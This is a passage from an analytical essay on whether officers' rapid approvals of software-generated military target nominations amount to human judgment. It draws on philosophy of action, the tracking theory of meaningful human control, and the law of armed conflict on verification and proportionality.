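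Two of their colleagues, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, disagree. In War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, they draw on wargames to argue that AI is good at processing data but cannot master the art of command. That claim covers future machines, so wargames with present ones can't settle it. They also warn that machines may rush people into decisions that are tactically efficient but strategically disastrous, and this warning doesn't depend on their claim about command.

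A better reply to Santoro is that a threshold set in advance cannot account for facts that emerge later about a particular case. Suppose engineers set the score so that 98 percent of test nominations above it are sound. That figure describes a group of cases. If an analyst hears a child's voice on the intercept, the figure no longer applies to that house, which now belongs to a much smaller group whose rate nobody has measured. The threshold also cannot account for the civilians a strike would kill, who may have arrived that morning.

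Santoro could answer that good rules would require recent images. A rule against striking any building without an image from the past month would probably have stopped the attack on the school in Minab, and planners could have written it years before the war. But such a rule works only if a person or program examines the new image and can stop the strike.

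## Is a decision made by recognition a judgment, in philosophy and in law?

A fire commander told Klein that he couldn't think of a single decision he had ever made. Klein thought the commander had been making decisions all along, because by Klein's definition people decide whenever they commit to a course of action that had plausible alternatives, even if they never notice or compare those alternatives.

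That definition covers every approval of a target nomination, since the supervisor could have refused. It applies even if the officer clicks through the queue without paying attention to the footage. Klein wanted to find out how experts work, so a broad definition suited him. People who call for human judgment over attacks want something narrower. US policy and the UN talks leave "judgment" undefined, but it has to mean at least that the decision depended on something about the target. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the person must also have weighed the reasons consciously.

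### Sharkey's case for deliberation

Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, argues that the person must deliberate about the target. He wrote the guidelines for states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wants limits on these weapons.

Sharkey borrows Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking, which is enough for riding a bicycle, and slow deliberation, which a diplomat needs. Deliberation uses attention and memory, so stress or a deadline easily disrupts it. People who then fall back on automatic thinking settle on one answer and stop doubting it. They read intentions into what they see, and may think men loading muckrakes onto a truck are loading rifles. They tend to accept whatever a computer suggests. They also overlook what is out of view, so a man firing a rifle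 may look hostile when he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats.

Sharkey then grades five arrangements between a person and a weapon system:

| What the person does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|
| Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| Chooses from a list of targets that a program supplies | Acceptable only if the person deliberates about them |
| Approves a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable |
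| Has a limited time to veto the program's selection | Unacceptable |
| Nothing, because the program selects and attacks | Unacceptable |

Most supervisors in the earlier cases approved targets that a program had selected. Sharkey rejects that arrangement because of automation bias, and cites an experiment by Mary Cummings on an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate.

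This argument is about error, so it depends on evidence that fast approvals go wrong, and that evidence is mixed. Very experienced radiology readers overruled false marks on brain scans, while inexperienced ones mostly didn't. Kahneman himself accepted that recognition can be skilled under the right conditions, and the weaknesses Sharkey lists are those of people who lack that skill.

Sharkey is more convincing when he says the supervisor needs time to consider whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, and whom else it may harm. An expert can recognise a launcher, but nobody can recognise from a picture that destroying it today is worth the lives of the family next door. That requires a comparison, and Klein's own results suggest that people turn to analysis when they have to justify a choice to others.

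Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapt Sharkey's levels into a more flexible set of "if-then" rules, in which the mission, the place and the way the weapon performs its task determine how much human control the law should require. Such rules could allow quick approval of an attack on missiles over open sea but forbid it for an attack on a man in an apartment block.

### Acting on reasons without deliberating

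Philosophers of action have a regress argument against the view that acting for a reason always requires deliberating first. Deliberating is itself something people do voluntarily and for reasons. If the view were true, people would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end. So people must be able to respond to some reasons directly. The argument shows only that this is possible, and a particular 20-second approval may still not have been a response to any reason.

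Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, proposes that a person acts for a reason by taking something as a reason. He offers this as a middle way between an account that requires deliberation and one that requires only a suitable desire and belief. A supervisor who sees a child in the footage and refuses at once seems to take the child's presence as a reason without going through any argument.

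Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, went further and held that beginners follow rules and weigh options, whereas experts simply see what the situation calls for and do it. He and his brother Stuart had an international chess master, Julio Kaplan, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read out to him about once a second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The result fits the view that his good moves didn't depend on conscious analysis, but it comes from one player, and chess gives players excellent feedback.

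Moral reactions might work in a similar way. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, points to neuroscience research suggesting that the emotional system behind moral intuitions learns, constantly updating a person's sense of what is good or bad in a situation. He was responding to psychologists who had treated that system as reacting like a pushed button. If Railton is right, a veteran's unease about a strike could be the product of years of evidence, even if the veteran can't explain it.

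Greene (2017), whom Railton criticises, replies that some intuitions that feel like the voice of duty may only reflect the limits of that kind of learning. Both agree that progress depends on understanding how the intuitions arise. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* adds that even if a sophisticated learning system produces our intuitions, anyone who relies on one in an argument must still give a reason to trust it.

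For target nominations, that last objection brings back Kahneman and Klein's conditions. A learning system can be rational and still learn the wrong thing. A supervisor who rarely hears of errors, for example, may come to feel at ease with the software for that reason alone. Dreyfus and Railton give good reason to say that a quick response can be a judgment, but whether a given supervisor's response is one depends on what that person has had the chance to learn.

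### Two supervisors and one truck

Suppose software correctly nominates a truck beside a warehouse as a rocket launcher, and two officers each approve the nomination in 20 seconds. Lind has watched this road on drone video for months. She looks at the footage, sees the steel legs that steady a launcher when it fires, sees nobody nearby and approves. Marsh sees that the software's score is above 90 and approves, as he does with every score above 90. The bomb destroys the launcher, and the records of the two approvals are identical.

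The difference between the officers appears only if the facts change. In the first four rows below, the software shows the same label and score.

| What might have been different | Lind | Marsh |
|---|---|---|
| The tube was a load of drainpipes | Refuses | Approves |
| Children were playing beside the truck | Refuses | Approves |
| The launcher had burned out, and the footage showed scorch marks | Refuses | Approves |
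| A family was sheltering in the warehouse, out of the camera's sight | Approves | Approves |
| The truck was the same launcher, but the score was 70 | Approves | Refuses |

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) explains why such differences matter. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which requires a person to act through a *reasons-responsive* process, one that would have led to a different decision had the relevant reasons been different. The process need not respond to every possible reason, but it must respond to reasons across a broad enough range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who knows that someone in the street needs help but still cannot leave the house lacks this kind of control. The theory concerns the process that actually produced the action, so Lind's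 approval is a judgment partly because the same process would have led her to refuse had the reasons been different.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A viewer watches Federer reach match point against Nadal at Wimbledon, switches off and concludes that Federer has won. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Federer does go on to win this year's match. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick therefore holds that a person knows a claim only if they would not believe it if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the equivalent condition for a system *tracking*.

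Marsh is like the viewer. An army could also measure tracking, because Nozick's two requirements match the rates used earlier to score supervisors. The share of false nominations that a supervisor refuses, *h*, measures how often he or she would have answered differently if the nomination had been false. The share of sound nominations approved, 1 − *f*, measures how often the supervisor accepts a true one. A supervisor whose *h* and *f* are equal is not tracking anything about the targets.

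The test has to cover what Lind would say about a truck full of drainpipes after the software had wrongly called it a launcher, because she might answer differently without that label. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, so an officer who is an excellent judge alone may be a poor one with the label on the screen.

A supervisor can also score well by responding to the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A supervisor could make the same mistake with planted test cases, for example by learning that the planted images are slightly sharper than real ones. Varying the irrelevant features of the test cases would expose this.

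Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open how responsive a supervisor has to be, and say that in practice people may have to set a reasonable threshold. Someone who misses a third of the drainpipe trucks is still judging them, though fallibly. It makes more sense to ask which facts a supervisor's approval responds to than whether it is a judgment overall. Lind's approval responds to the truck and to anyone in view, but not to the people inside the warehouse.

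Sharkey would reject both approvals because neither officer had time to deliberate. Dreyfus and Railton could accept Lind's as a skilled response if her months on that road had taught her the right lessons, but they would find no skill in Marsh's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also distinguish between the officers, but their theory applies to the whole system of people and machines, which complicates the verdict on Marsh. Suppose the classifier nearly always gives drainpipes a low score, so that a truck carrying them would usually never reach him. The system as a whole then responds to what the truck is carrying, even though Marsh doesn't.

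Their definition allows for this because it requires the system to track the reasons of some human being, who could be a designer or a policy-maker and need not be the operator. So the strike could be under meaningful human control although Marsh judged nothing. That seems right as an account of control, and it shows that a strike can be under human control without anyone having judged the particular target. Nobody made a judgment about this truck, since whoever set the threshold at 90 was judging a class of trucks.

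Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's second condition, *tracing*, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in the system's design or use. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. Similarly, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result. Marsh is therefore responsible for his click even though he exercised no judgment.

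If Marsh's commander ordered him to approve everything above 90, much of the responsibility traces back to the commander. But tracing responsibility works properly only if it leads to someone who understands what the system can do. Suppose the commander took a score of 90 to mean a 90 percent chance that the target was lawful, when it only measured how well the image fitted the label. Responsibility would then trace back to someone who did not understand the choice they had made.

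### Supervisors who cannot say why

Lind could probably mention the steel legs if an inspector asked. Michael Riley, on HMS Gloucester, made the correct call, but the radar tapes disproved his explanation of it. If the blip had been a returning jet, it would have appeared closer to the shore, and he would presumably have held fire. By the tracking test, he therefore made a real judgment. Under Sharkey's guidelines, it would count for little, since it involved next to no deliberation.

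Being able to give a reason for a decision proves less than it seems to. Marsh could truthfully say afterwards that he saw a long tube on a truck, so an inspector who relied on explanations might pass him and fail Riley.

An officer's inability to give reasons still matters to everyone else, because a superior or a court that hears only "I just knew" cannot tell whether the officer is like Riley or like Marsh. When the question is what an object is, a measured record can replace an explanation. If an officer has caught most of the planted false launchers for a year, it doesn't matter much that the officer can't describe the cue.

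No such record is possible for decisions about whether the expected deaths were worth it, because nobody has a correct answer to check them against. Others can examine only the officer's stated reasons. An officer may be an expert at recognizing launchers without being able to say why a truck is one. But if the officer can't say why the launcher was worth four civilian lives, others have no grounds to think the officer compared the two.

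### The duty to verify

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to check their targets, but it sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't prescribe a way of thinking. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are neither civilians nor civilian objects. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard the duty to verify as customary law, which binds all states.

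Someone can judge well and still breach this duty, or meet it while exercising almost no judgment. Suppose Lind's truck wasn't going anywhere, and another camera could have shown who was in the warehouse within ten minutes. She recognized the launcher skillfully and correctly, but she skipped a feasible check. Marsh might not have breached the duty if an analyst had properly verified the target an hour earlier and nothing had changed since, because the duty falls on planners as well as on the person who gives the final approval. If nobody had looked at the footage, his 20-second approval would be very hard to defend, since watching it was plainly feasible.

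The duty depends largely on the word "feasible". When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the word means what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Lawyers still argue about how much military considerations count. On any reading, the duty requires less when time is short. A battery facing an incoming missile can check little more than the flight path and an identification signal. If a launcher is about to drive off, there may be time to replay the video and make a radio call. If the target is a warehouse that will be there tomorrow, staff can order a new image and ask someone who knows the street.

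An army that creates its own hurry shouldn't get the same allowance. If a long queue counted as a circumstance that limits what is feasible, a commander could reduce the duty by demanding more targets. But the commander who sets the pace also plans attacks, so it makes sense to ask what was feasible for the commander as well as for the officer at the screen. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal took a similar view. It called the obligation high but not absolute, and said a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets.

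On the reported facts of the strike on the school in Minab, a hurried reviewer with an outdated file may have had few options, but the organisation had had years to correct it.

Lawyers judge the person's decision by what a reasonable commander would have done, which Dorsey describes as what a trained and competent commander would decide under similar conditions, in good faith and on the information known at the time. The limit to information known at the time goes back to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to much of northern Norway in 1944 while retreating from Soviet troops. The pursuit he feared never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge, though it convicted him on others. The judges held that he might have been wrong, but that the situation as it appeared to him could honestly have led him to think the destruction necessary.

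The Rendulic rule protects a supervisor misled by a bad database, but it would give much less protection to one who knew little because he hadn't looked. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, trying the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić for the siege of Sarajevo, asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. The judges were applying the rule against excessive civilian harm, but the same reasoning fits verification. William Rogers of the USS Vincennes honestly believed he faced an F-14, so the harder issue is whether the ship's team made reasonable use of the correct data on its screens.

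Hathaway and Khan (2024) argue in *“Mistakes” in War* that honest mistakes can still bring criminal liability. They show that several international courts have treated recklessness as criminal intent, though not consistently. Armies seldom act on these rulings. In 2015, US aircraft hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 staff and patients. The military disciplined 16 people and concluded that nobody had committed a war crime.

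A prosecutor could argue that an officer was reckless if he approved nominations without checking them, knowing that one in ten was false. The officer would answer that his superiors had authorised this, which might shift part of the blame to them without removing his own. It is uncertain which argument would win.

### How many civilian deaths are too many

Even when the target is verified as a real launcher, attacking it is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. This rule, called *proportionality*, sets no numerical threshold.

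*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people who know the rule apply it the same way. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the researchers surveyed 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 US and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Participants read two wartime scenarios and said how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

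The researchers examined whether experts agreed with one another, responded to the relevant factors, and resisted bias. Unlike the public, experts and officers responded well to the relevant factors. An earlier study, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, found something similar among 331 lawyers and legal academics who judged cases of targeted killing. But in the 2020 experiment, neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves. Americans and non-Americans differed widely, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American ones.

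This result exposes a gap in the tracking test. One officer might accept up to 3 civilian deaths to destroy a certain launcher, while another might accept up to 30. Each refuses when the expected toll exceeds their limit and accepts more deaths for a more valuable target. Both respond to the right reasons, so both are exercising judgment. But if destroying the launcher is expected to kill 20 people in a building, whether the strike goes ahead depends on which officer is on shift.

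The experiment also bears on whether anyone can have expert intuition about proportionality. Kahneman and Klein hold that such intuition requires feedback, but no event after a strike shows that 20 deaths were too many. An officer can learn to estimate how many people will die, because that has a true answer, but practice cannot teach how many deaths a given military advantage justifies. That counts heavily against quick approvals in which one person decides everything with a click. More time would not necessarily bring agreement, since the experts disagreed even though they were answering a survey rather than working through a strike queue. It would mainly help officers find out who is in the building.

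Some armies have dealt with the problem by setting a limit on expected civilian deaths in advance. Dorsey describes the *non-combatant casualty cutoff value*, a policy used by the United States and some allies. If the expected deaths fall below the value, officers may be able to approve a strike without asking a higher authority. One of Abraham's sources said that in Gaza, the army could, without special permission, bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, even if the strike would kill 20 civilians.

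A supervisor who checks that an estimate of 14 is below a limit of 20 is doing arithmetic. Whoever chose 20 made the judgment, without knowing what any particular strike would achieve. Dorsey objects that the law requires a case-by-case assessment. A fixed limit does at least stop the decision from depending on who is on shift, which is the consistency Santoro wants. It does the least damage as a ceiling that requires officers to refer harder cases to their superiors, and the most when they treat it as an allowance to use in full.

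Some of those involved drew other lessons. Amichai Cohen, a lawyer at the Israel Democracy Institute, concluded that people applying the rule should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation after it. *In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up article, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether the experts can give practical guidance. It suggests understanding proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person who decides. Cohen's advice is easier to act on, but it depends on investigations that armies often don't carry out.

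### Lawyers on quick approval

In a 2025 paper, Dorsey doubts that quick approvals of software nominations can satisfy these duties. Dorsey is concerned with how a very long list of nominations affects the reasonable commander. The resulting time pressure may lead staff to skip the steps that verify targets. Commanders may also anchor on the software's first estimate of casualties and adjust too little when new information arrives. Over time, they may lose the ability to make the assessment without help. Dorsey cites evidence for the skipped steps, but the loss of skill is a prediction.

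In April 2026 Villar made a more sweeping argument in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, separating human control, meaning that a person can intervene in time, from human judgment, meaning that the person can assess whether this target is lawful in its context. An "approve" button guarantees only control. Villar argues that software that turns raw data into a finished target profile strips out the context an operator needs to judge the target. The clearest example is a civilian who may be taking a direct part in the fighting, because whether that person is a lawful target depends on what they are doing at the time.

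Villar accepts systems that only present gathered information and leave people to pick out the targets. This distinction is useful but too sharp, because a nomination with live footage attached is both a profile and a presentation of information, and Lind could use it to assess the truck. Villar's argument fits the Lavender nominations far better, since officers reportedly approved those names without looking at the raw intelligence.

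Legal writers on the other side mostly defend the wider process instead of the click. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop asking whether a human is "in the loop", partly because the phrase sets no standard for the quality of the person's involvement. DiNapoli agrees with Villar up to this point, but thinks that officials who concentrate on the final step overlook human work done earlier. DiNapoli argues that the goal should be meaningful human control, which armed forces can establish in various ways at different stages of developing and using a system, and that US practice already applies such a standard, though disjointedly. On this approach, a quick approval could be lawful as the last step of a careful process.

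Wood, at Hamburg University of Technology, goes further and argues that armed forces may permissibly use systems that select and attack targets with no human input or oversight at the time. If that is right, the lack of judgment at the moment of approval is not by itself a decisive objection. But it would be an odd defence of the approval, since it implies that the supervisor was not needed.

Villar and DiNapoli disagree less than they seem to. Both reject the idea that a person's presence is enough. Villar doubts that general decisions made beforehand can settle doubtful cases, and DiNapoli stresses how much people can decide beforehand. DiNapoli's approach seems sound for an object whose nature doesn't change, such as a radar mast that analysts verified yesterday, and the final approval can be fast if someone checks that nothing has changed. Villar's objection holds for a person, or for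 a building that people move in and out of, because the facts that determine whether the attack is lawful may be only minutes old.

An army that relies on earlier judgment also has to maintain it. Hathaway and Khan's article argues, in a part on reform to which Khan did not contribute, that punishing more individuals will not reduce errors caused by faulty systems. It would instead emphasize states' legal obligation to correct systems that keep producing the same mistakes. To meet that obligation, a state would have to be able to say who verified a target, what they looked at and when.
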